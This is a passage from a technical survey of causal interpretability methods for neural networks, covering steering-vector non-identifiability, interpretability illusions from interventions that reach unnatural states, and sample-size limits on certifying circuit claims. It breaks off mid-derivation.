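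A different approach is to set stricter requirements for where each variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions even when we don't know where in the network each variable is represented. It therefore requires each concept to have its own block of learned coordinates. That requirement alone does not exclude the map in the theorem's proof, which also gives each variable its own coordinate. The outcome still depends on which changes of coordinates the analyst allows.

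*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends choosing maps case by case. Researchers with reason to think a variable is stored linearly should use linear maps, and others will have to weigh accuracy against complexity. The four researchers are inclined to trust the linear maps in the names task, whose accuracy rose as the model learned. But they say they cannot justify this formally, and the linear map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests even a linear map can learn part of the task.

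## When a direction is added at one layer and only outputs are read

An interchange intervention changes the activations differently for every pair of inputs. A steering vector is one fixed list of numbers that the experimenter adds to a layer's activations on every run, for example to make a model write more formally. Steering doesn't require training an alignment map. Even so, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a vector that works isn't necessarily the model's own direction for formality, because infinitely many other vectors would have changed the output in the same way.

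### Making and using a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one trait. One prompt might ask for a formal message about some topic and the other for a casual message about the same topic. Venkatesh and Kurapath run 50 such pairs, record the activations $h$ of one layer at the last token of each prompt, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big].$$

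Anything the two prompts in a pair share, such as the topic, should largely cancel. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes another method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of activations and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary. To steer, one replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the later layers run as usual.

The experimenter chose $v$, so there is no doubt about which vector went in. The doubt is whether $v$ has any special standing in the model. One explanation holds that formality lies along $v$ and a rival holds that it lies along some other vector $v'$, and the experimenter has only the outputs to decide between them. (Steering may not require an answer, since controlling a trait may take no more than finding the subspace that holds it, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*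 (2026) suggests.)

### The null-space argument

Let $o(h)$ be the model's scores for every possible next token, given the activations $h$ at the steered layer. For a small change,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian at the prompt $x$, a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of the layer. Each entry is the rate at which that token's score changes with that coordinate.

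Suppose that some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$. Such vectors make up the null space of the Jacobian. Then

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ change the output by the same amount, to first order. The same is true of $v + 2v_0$, $v - 5v_0$ and so on, which gives infinitely many vectors that point in different directions. If the layer has $d$ coordinates and the Jacobian has rank $r$, the equivalence class of $v$ is a flat space of dimension $d - r$.

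The approximation's error grows with $\alpha^2$. The error is zero for networks built from piecewise-linear units, as long as the added vector doesn't switch any unit on or off, but language models also contain smooth non-linear functions. Two vectors that produce similar outputs at a small $\alpha$ could therefore produce different outputs at a larger one. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the exact case to future work.

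They also give an argument that needs no approximation. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$, and the weights that read them by $A^{-1}$, gives a new network that computes the same function but has the steering vector $Av$ instead of $v$. The argument is correct, but it compares two networks with different weights. A researcher who has the weights knows which network is under study, so the argument gives no new reason to doubt $v$ in that network.

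### Two prompts that fix the vector

The Jacobian depends on the prompt, and this matters a great deal for how far the null-space argument reaches. Take a layer with three coordinates and an output with two scores. At prompt A and prompt B, let the Jacobians be

$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At prompt A the output responds to the first two coordinates, so the third is free. At prompt B the third coordinate has an effect and the second is free. With $\alpha = 1$, three candidate vectors change the output as follows:

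| Vector added | Change at prompt A | Change at prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| (2, 1, 7) | (2, 1) | (2, 7) |
| (2, 5, 3) | (2, 5) | (2, 3) |

Prompt A can't separate the top two rows, and prompt B can't separate the top row from the bottom one. An experimenter who runs both prompts can recover all three coordinates, because the only vector in both Jacobians' null spaces is zero.

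Real models could easily behave like this, because the prompt affects what later layers take from a position. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) call a direction context-coherent if pushing along it has the same effect in every context. They computed Jacobians for 96 prompts in four open models and found that the average Jacobian did not resemble the individual ones. Their comparison used the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, which measure its strongest responses, so it shows that Jacobians vary between prompts but not whether their null spaces do.

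Venkatesh and Kurapath define two steering vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs for all prompts and all strengths. Their proposition states that every vector has infinitely many equivalents in the linear approximation. But the proof takes $v_0$ from the null space of a single Jacobian, although the Jacobian can differ between prompts. In the example above, the Jacobian has a null space at every prompt, yet no two vectors are equivalent by their definition. The proof shows only that the vector cannot be identified from a single prompt, or from several prompts that share a null space.

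In an appendix, they accept that with many prompts only the intersection of the null spaces matters. They assert that this intersection contains nonzero vectors because all prompts probe the same part of the output space. Their example for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048 coordinates per layer, is a list of prompts that all measure dimensions 1 to 139 and miss the remaining 1,909. They did not compute the Jacobians, so this overlap between prompts is an assumption. If each Jacobian had rank 139 but different prompts measured different dimensions, 15 prompts could be enough to determine the whole vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates and their estimated rank of 57, as few as 72 prompts could be enough.

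### Is there a null space at all?

Even for a single prompt, the argument holds only if the Jacobian's rank is less than $d$, but the proposition's assumptions require only that the rank be at least 1. A typical vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has coordinates, so the shape of the table doesn't by itself make any direction invisible. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead expect the effective rank, which ignores very weak responses, to be far below $d$.

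They estimate the invisible part from how activations vary over 200 prompts. This method would find a large null space in almost any model, because 200 points can vary in at most 199 independent directions around their mean. It would assign at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions to the null space, whatever the later layers did with them. Variation is also a poor guide to influence. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a strong average effect on the output may account for an arbitrarily small share of the variance in the activations. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, for example, hardly varied between questions, yet the model relied on them.

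In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples. In the middle layers, the most strongly transmitted direction typically came through a hundred to a thousand times as strongly as the weakest. In the early and late layers, the ratio was closer to a million. These ratios are finite, so the layers severely weakened some directions but did not erase them.

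The weakening accumulates across layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers, the product had an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096. Their measure weights each direction by its squared gain, so it can be close to 7 even if thousands of other directions still have a faint effect. This supports a weaker version of the null-space claim, in which many vectors have nearly the same effect on the output, although a long enough vector or a precise enough measurement would distinguish them. The result doesn't show whether different prompts share their weak directions, because each layer received a single token at a time. The rest of the prompt therefore couldn't influence the Jacobian through attention, which is one of the main ways J_A and J_B could come to differ in a real model.

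### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they extracted a vector $v$, drew a random vector $v_\perp$ perpendicular to it, and steered the model with $v$ and with $v' = v + v_\perp$. They scored the generated texts for the trait and measured the gap between the two sets of scores with Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ under 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other.

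They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the measured effects were similar. Null spaces could explain this, but only if they hold most of each vector. Two vectors of equal length with identical effects must have the same visible part. If their cosine is −0.54, that part accounts for at most 23% of each vector's squared length, and the invisible parts point more than 120 degrees apart. A few comparisons in the paper showed larger differences, with effect sizes of around 0.7.

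The scores could also be close because steering barely changed the trait, in which case any two vectors would appear equivalent, even a good one and a useless one. To rule this out, we need to know how much $v$ raised the score above that of unsteered text. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot formality at zero strength and several positive strengths, but they don't report how much steering changed any of the traits. We can't assume that it changed them much. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven kinds of prompt for extracting vectors. All seven gave vectors that worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

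Results from an earlier version of the paper, which covered formality, politeness and humour, make the duller explanation more likely. In that version, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with $v_\perp$ alone. If $v_\perp$ were in the null space, it would have no effect. They report that it had between 95.6% and 101.5% of the effect of $v$, and take this as evidence of equivalence. But they argue elsewhere that a random vector produces only diffuse changes that push no trait in a consistent direction, so it should leave formality unchanged. Both claims can be true if unsteered text scored about as high as steered text. For example, if unsteered text scored 0.90 and steered text 0.92, a vector with no effect would reach 98% of the steered score.

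They had also predicted that equivalent vectors would give highly correlated scores, but the correlations in the earlier version were between −0.03 and 0.41. They attribute the lowest ones to a ceiling in the scoring, which combined counts of marker words with features such as sentence length. This is plausible, but a ceiling would also hide any difference between $v$ and $v'$, so it weakens the evidence from the small effect sizes as well as from the correlations.

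Another difficulty is that a vector perpendicular to $v$ can still change the output. At prompt A, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular and have the same effect, but (0, 1, 0) is also perpendicular to the first and has a different effect. A random perpendicular direction will usually have a component that affects the output. The paper's measurements confirm this, because the perpendicular directions moved the models' token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The outputs therefore differed, but a trait score computed from them stayed roughly the same. A summary that discards most of the output will always put more vectors in one equivalence class.

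The design also makes it easier for $v'$ to match the effect of $v$, because $v'$ contains $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that they chose the size of the perturbation so that $v'$ was about as long as $v$. Adding a perpendicular vector always makes the sum longer, so either the perturbation was very small or they rescaled the sum. If they added a perturbation as long as $v$ and then rescaled the sum to the length of $v$, $v'$ still steers along $v$ at 71% of the original strength. One would expect that component to produce a similar effect even if $v$ were the only direction that mattered.

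### What would narrow the class

Recording a later layer, in addition to the output, can only help. The Jacobian from the steered layer to the output is the product of the Jacobian up to the recorded layer and the Jacobian from there on:

$$J_{\text{output}} = J_{\text{later}}\, J_{\text{earlier}}.$$

Anything that $J_{\text{earlier}}$ sends to zero is also missing from the output, but a difference between two vectors may reach the recorded layer and disappear before the output. The closer the recording is to the steered layer, the less of the vector has faded. In Llama, where no single layer erased a direction, a precise recording one layer later would in principle be enough to distinguish any two vectors.

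In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used activation patching to examine a model's internals while steering it to refuse requests. They found that vectors from different methods worked through interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer. The vectors acted mainly on what the attention heads copy between positions, and much less on which positions the heads attend to. Holding all the attention scores fixed reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. Cheng and colleagues could also remove 85% to 96% of a vector's entries and keep most of its effect, and some of the entries that mattered were the same across methods. The vectors therefore seem to share a part that produces most of the effect, while most of their other entries contribute little. If so, the shared part may be identifiable even though no single vector is.

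To test whether prompts share a null space, one could compute the Jacobians for many prompts, search for a vector $v_0$ that has almost no effect on any of them, and add it to the activations on new prompts. If the new prompts share the null space, the token scores should barely change, whether or not $v$ is also added. Running the same prompts with no steering, with $v$ alone, and with a random vector of the same norm as $v_0$ would show whether the measurement can detect a change. Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the topic and genre of their test prompts and report that the equivalence persisted, but new prompts don't help if the trait score was already insensitive.

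Researchers can also narrow the class by making assumptions. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest requiring the vector to have few non-zero entries, or using independent component analysis, which looks for factors that vary independently. They have not tested these remedies, and they warn that a sparsity requirement could weaken steering if the true factors are not sparse. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the model's direction is (2, 1, 3) and the experimenter has only prompt A. Every vector of the form (2, 1, $t$) then fits. Choosing either the sparsest or the shortest of these gives a unique answer, (2, 1, 0), but a test with prompt B would show that it is wrong.

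## When interventions put the network in states it never reaches by itself

A steering vector can push a layer's activations to values that no prompt would produce. Many of the other interventions discussed so far can do the same, and it is then unclear what an experimenter can infer from the results about the network's ordinary behaviour. But an experimenter who uses only natural states, the ones the network reaches on ordinary inputs, may learn too little.

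To see why, let $h$ be the full state of one layer, and suppose everything later in the network depends only on $h$, so the output is $y = F(h)$. If an intervention puts the layer in a natural state, some ordinary run also reaches that state and gives the same output, so we learn nothing about $F$ from the intervention that we could not learn from observation. Ordinary runs could not separate the four rules for $h_1$ and $h_2$ because the rules differ only in the states (0, 1) and (1, 0), which those runs never reach.

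Artificial states can distinguish between the rules, but the network's response to them may depend on components that play no part in ordinary runs. An experimenter who sees the predicted output may then attribute it to the wrong mechanism.

### A patch that activates an unused unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example. A network takes in a number $x$ and has three hidden units:

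$$a = x, \qquad b = 0, \qquad c = x, \qquad y = 2b + c.$$

The output does not depend on $a$. It would change if $b$ changed, but $b$ is always 0, so the input affects the output only through $c$. Patching $c$ from a run on $x = 1$ into a run on $x = 0$ therefore changes the output from 0 to 1.

Now patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies midway between $a$ and $b$. The two runs have the states $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$, which differ by $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$. The patched state is therefore

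$$(0, 0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 = 1$. This is the same result as patching $c$, although $c$ is still 0. The patch works because $a$ differs between the two runs and $b$ can affect the output. Patching either unit alone would have changed nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch makes $v$ look like the network's representation of $x$ when it has really activated a dormant pathway.

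They found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. On the names task, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They searched in two places: the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights ignore, and patched along what was left:

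| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's margin | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, though the removal should have made no difference if the MLP really used that direction. Patching the whole layer even strengthens the right answer slightly. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, so DAS can find genuine directions as well as illusory ones.

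Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, whether or not the MLP takes part in the communication. This may explain why editing one layer's weights can make a language model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even if other tests suggest that the layer doesn't store the fact. The researchers show that such edits are nearly equivalent to patches along a single direction in some layers of GPT-2 XL, so an edit could succeed by creating a new pathway.

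### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion would also classify good explanations as illusions.

In the toy network, the output does not change when $a$ changes, or when $b$ falls by 1 and $c$ rises by 2. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which is unit $c$ alone, therefore has a part that does not affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching with the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives only 20% of the original effect, so $c$ seems to be an illusion even though it carries the signal.

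The effect is 20% only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 restores the whole effect in this network, because the rescaled remainder is the only direction the output depends on. Wu and colleagues, who note that the original experiments rescaled such vectors, expect rescaling to weaken the effect further. Rescaling also restores the whole effect for the illusory direction $v$, whose remainder has 40% of the effect beforehand. Neither version of the test singles out $v$ in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point.

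They also offer another description of the network. If we replace $a$ and $b$ with $p = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (b-a)/\sqrt{2}$, the output becomes

$$y = \sqrt{2}\,p + \sqrt{2}\,q + c = x - x + x.$$

The network now seems to hold three copies of its input, two of which cancel. Patching along $v$ changes $p$ but not $q$, so those two copies no longer cancel. On this view, the patch reveals something real about how the network represents $x$.

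Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading and think it possible but unlikely in real models. They found illusory directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned. It would also be surprising if almost every unused MLP layer contained two strong signals that cancelled almost exactly. Finally, redescribing GPT-2 in this way would mix the MLP with the residual stream, even though researchers have often found that different kinds of component do different jobs.

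The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently, although their measurements agree. Wu and colleagues changed 4% of answers by patching the MLP and 70% by patching the residual stream. They see 4% as a failure to find anything. They also give little weight to a reduced margin, because the margin halves if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, yet the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect this large would together reliably change the answer.

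Their experiments on facts are weaker evidence. Each direction was trained and scored on the same single pair of facts, so it may simply make the network give the other answer.

No experiment on the toy network can settle the dispute, because the two descriptions are the same function in different coordinates and give the same result for every intervention. The same was true of Alice's and Bob's accounts of the XOR network. The groups disagree about which coordinates are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues use the boundaries between a model's components to decide, whereas Wu and colleagues don't think those boundaries should have priority.

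### How often interventions leave the natural states

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts ask how common artificial states are. They begin with a proof for a layer with two coordinates, in which the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

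$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r.$$

The patched state is therefore outside the disc, even though each of its coordinates has a value that occurs naturally.

They also prove more generally that swapping coordinates never leads out of a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. This is because swapping in one coordinate at a time can produce any combination. If the set is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

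The theorem makes the dilemma precise for this kind of patching. The only natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a swap can produce the unnatural state (1, 0), which helps separate the four rules. If every combination occurred naturally, no swap could produce an unnatural state, but ordinary runs would already have separated the rules.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models from the Llama family. The first adds the average difference between two kinds of activations. The second replaces activations with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a combination of a few features. The third is a version of DAS that learns how many coordinates to swap. They compared natural and altered states by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far you would have to move one set of points to turn it into the other. For all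 three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two samples of natural states. They note that this doesn't show that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

Some researchers now check this for their own interventions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in the model Gemma 3 left the activations very similar to the originals, with cosines above 0.99. This is weak evidence, because two natural activations usually had a cosine above 0.997, so the measure is barely sensitive to differences that matter. A comparison with the next position in the text is more convincing, because the interventions shifted the activations there by a similar amount but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore can't explain the results, although a dormant pathway specific to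 the first position still could.

Ablation tests of circuits also create artificial states, because they change the signals that the circuit receives from the rest of the network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits using a standard score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's output probabilities. They counted how often the circuit with the better score performed worse on new prompts. On a task about the order of years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zero. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases from their experiments where the wrong ranking had persisted.

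Their measure of performance is itself an ablation test that uses signals from other prompts, so it favours scores computed in the same way. The 53.4% therefore partly reflects a disagreement between two kinds of ablation, but the 4.4% doesn't.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Moving the network out of its natural states can be harmless. A change has no effect on the output if it lies in the null space of everything that follows, as the invisible part of a steering vector does. Similarly, if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, replacing a positive value with a larger one creates a new combination of values without changing the behaviour.

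Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim. A change that has no effect on the output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer. An experimenter may even want to push the network in a direction thought to be irrelevant, to check that it is.

Their example of a harmful departure has four input coordinates and three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 when its weighted sum is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than 0, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$:

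| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but in the first case it works only through unit 3, which is never active in ordinary runs. An experimenter who recorded only the class would not notice this.

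An artificial state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that depends on the context. The altered first B state gives class A, as intended, when this number is 0.5, but it gives class C when the number is 0.9, although no ordinary run produces class C at that value. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

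One safeguard is to move each altered state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states. In the example, this stops unit 3 from becoming active, and the network no longer assigns the state to class A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original success came from the artificial state. However, the safeguard also undoes the second success, which used unit 1, an ordinary part of how the network recognises class A. The safeguard moves both altered states to the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are 0. The average of two natural states may not be one that the network treats as natural.

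### A loss that keeps interventions close to natural states

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose changing how DAS is trained. The usual loss depends only on the output. They add a second loss that penalises the distance between the patched state and a natural state with the intended values.

On the names task, suppose the experimenter changes the pattern of the sentence about Mary and John from ABBA to ABAB. A natural state with the intended values comes from the same sentence with Mary as the giver. If several such states are available, the target $h_{\text{CL}}$ is their average. For a patched state $\hat h$, the added loss is

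$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

and a weight $\epsilon$ sets how much it counts relative to the usual DAS loss.

Grant and colleagues tried this on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using an existing DAS experiment. With a small $\epsilon$, the patched states moved closer to the natural ones while the interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

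They also tested a modified loss on a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes. This loss applies only to the coordinates that stand for the algorithm's variables. Replacing the ordinary DAS loss with it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%. Alignment maps trained with it on four of the classes also worked better on four others with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, those with a smaller distance tended to do better on new classes, although this doesn't show that the smaller distance caused the improvement.

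None of these tests checks whether the loss prevents harmful departures, because nobody knew which successes had relied on hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance only lowers the risk.

### Testing with planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway responds only when a signal exceeds the highest value any test prompt produces, so the models' answers to those prompts stay the same. Switching the pathways off after a successful intervention shows whether the success depended on them.

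An intervention's distance from the network's natural states was a poor indicator of whether it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to the natural states than genuine successes. Given one success of each kind, choosing the more distant one by either of two common measures would identify the planted pathway only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

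When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models for the same task, it readily used the planted pathways. Most kinds of pathway supplied over half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. Liu and Chen then tried a penalty related to the one Grant and colleagues propose, but applied it to activity in later layers instead of the patched state. In GPT-2, the only model they tried it on, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also barred DAS from using the model's genuine direction, it succeeded less often, and nearly all of its remaining successes relied on planted pathways despite the penalty.

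To look for natural cases, they developed a test that reruns an intervention while keeping each later neuron within its usual range for that answer. If much of the decision margin disappears, the intervention probably relied on unusual activity. In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions with standard methods. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a task about singular and plural verbs, where the test flagged about 30% of successes when they barred DAS from using the genuine direction.

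These results suggest that the problem is rarer in practice than Makelov and colleagues feared, but the test misses nearly all wrong successes of one kind. It caught 80% to 94% of them when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

### What the remedy removes

The toy network of Makelov and colleagues shows what a penalty on distance would favour. Three different patches from $x = 1$ into $x = 0$ change the output to 1:

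| Direction patched | Patched state | Distance to the nearest natural state | Distance to the natural state for $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ alone | (0, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (½, ½, 0) | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The illusory patch in the second row is closer to the natural states than the patch of $c$ alone, which fits what Liu and Chen found in language models. The loss that Grant and colleagues propose uses the distance in the last column, so it is correctly lower for $c$ than for the illusory direction. But it is lowest for the third direction, whose patch copies the whole state from the other run. Copying the whole state cannot show whether the output depends on $a$ or on $c$. To find out, the experimenter has to patch one without the other, which always creates an artificial state.

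The same thing happens with the names task. If the patched state exactly matched the natural state for the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, the model would output "John" because that correctly completes the sentence. Every algorithm that solves the task predicts this, so the output would be no evidence for any of them. A close match would still tell us something about the earlier layers, since it would show that the chosen coordinates contain most of what changes with the pattern, but it would not show how the later layers use them.

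A strong penalty on distance therefore removes some of the interventions that identification needs, while a weak one, like the small $\epsilon$ in the 7-billion-parameter model, allows them but also allows hidden pathways. Penalising unusual activity only in later layers, as Liu and Chen do, seems a better compromise, because it allows an artificial state if the network then processes it in a familiar way. But a more sensitive version would also remove interventions that identification needs. In the state (0, 1), each unit has an ordinary value and only the combination is new, so a detector that flagged every unusual combination would flag the experiment that distinguishes AND from OR.

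Experimenters can sometimes avoid the choice by finding new inputs, because a combination missing from one dataset may occur naturally in another. Grant and colleagues had to generate extra text for the 7-billion-parameter model because the original data seldom contained a natural state with the intended values. New inputs cannot help with $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are equal on every input. Anyone who plans to remove or alter one of these units needs to know which of the four rules is right, although predicting the network's ordinary outputs doesn't require it.

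## When the number of interventions is limited

In the toy network with two hidden units, a single ablation of $h_1$ ruled out two of the four rules, because the network responds to that ablation the same way every time. But claims about language models are usually about averages over prompts. For example, a researcher might claim that swapping the outputs of three attention heads changes the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts of a certain kind. Nobody can run all of those prompts, so the researcher has to infer the average from a sample, even if every intervention is allowed. He et al. work out how large a sample a given claim needs, and which claims no sample can establish.

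### How much evidence a trial provides

In their theory, the experimenter chooses from a finite list of actions. Each action $a$ consists of choosing an input, perhaps overwriting internal values, running the network, and recording something. If $\theta$ is the true mechanism, the result of action $a$ follows a probability distribution $P^a_\theta$. Even a deterministic network gives random results if the experimenter draws the prompts at random.

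A claim has the form $F(\theta) > c$, where $F$ is a number that depends on the mechanism, such as a success rate, and $c$ is a fixed value. The set $\mathcal{H}_c$ contains the mechanisms for which the claim is false, those with $F \le c$. A certificate of level $\alpha$ is a rule for when to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it is at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs and however the experimenter chooses the next action.

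To rule out a falsifying mechanism $\theta'$, the experimenter needs results that are more probable under $\theta$ than under $\theta'$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence of this kind one trial gives on average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same. (All logarithms here are natural.) The information distance from the true mechanism to the falsifying ones is

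$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}_c}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big),$$

where $w_a$ is the share of trials that the experimenter spends on action $a$. The sum is the average evidence per trial against one falsifying mechanism. The infimum takes the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum takes the best way to divide up the trials.

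He and colleagues prove that if $D^*(\theta) = 0$, no certificate will assert the claim with probability greater than $\alpha$, even after unlimited trials. An experimenter could do as well by ignoring the data and asserting the claim at random with probability $\alpha$. If $D^*(\theta) > 0$, certification is possible, but any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

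$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}$$

trials. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, an experimenter can come arbitrarily close to this minimum in relative terms, even without knowing the best division of trials in advance. The certificate that does so compares how probable the data are under a fixed mixture of mechanisms and under the best-fitting falsifying mechanism. It asserts the claim once the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$.

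To see the formula at work, suppose that the output of the toy network flips 10% of the time. The true rule is $y = h_1$, and the claim is that the output needs $h_1$ at $x = 1$, which is false under $h_2$ and OR. An ordinary run gives no evidence, because its result has the same distribution under every rule. After setting $h_1$ to 0 at $x = 1$, the output is 1 with probability 0.1 under the true rule and 0.9 under $h_2$ or OR. The divergence is

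$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76,$$

and no other action does better. With $\alpha = 0.05$, certification takes an average of at least $3.00/1.76 \approx 1.7$ trials.

Suppose that the true rule is AND, the claim is that the output depends on $h_2$, and the experimenter can ablate only $h_1$. The claim is false under the rule $y = h_1$, but that rule gives the same results as AND for every available action, so $D^*$ is zero. $D^*$ is zero whenever a true claim is not identifiable from the available actions, as with claims that distinguish He and colleagues' two identically behaving networks. The condition $D^* > 0$ is slightly stricter than identifiability, because $D^*$ is also zero if mechanisms that make the claim false come arbitrarily close to the true one without matching it.

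### The cost of a success rate

On the names task, He and colleagues run pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. At the last token of one prompt, they replace the outputs of a set $S$ of heads with those heads' outputs on the other prompt. The replacement succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. Let $\mu_S$ be the share of prompt pairs on which it succeeds, and suppose the claim is that $\mu_S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 90%.

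The falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out has a success rate of exactly $\tau$. The information distance is therefore

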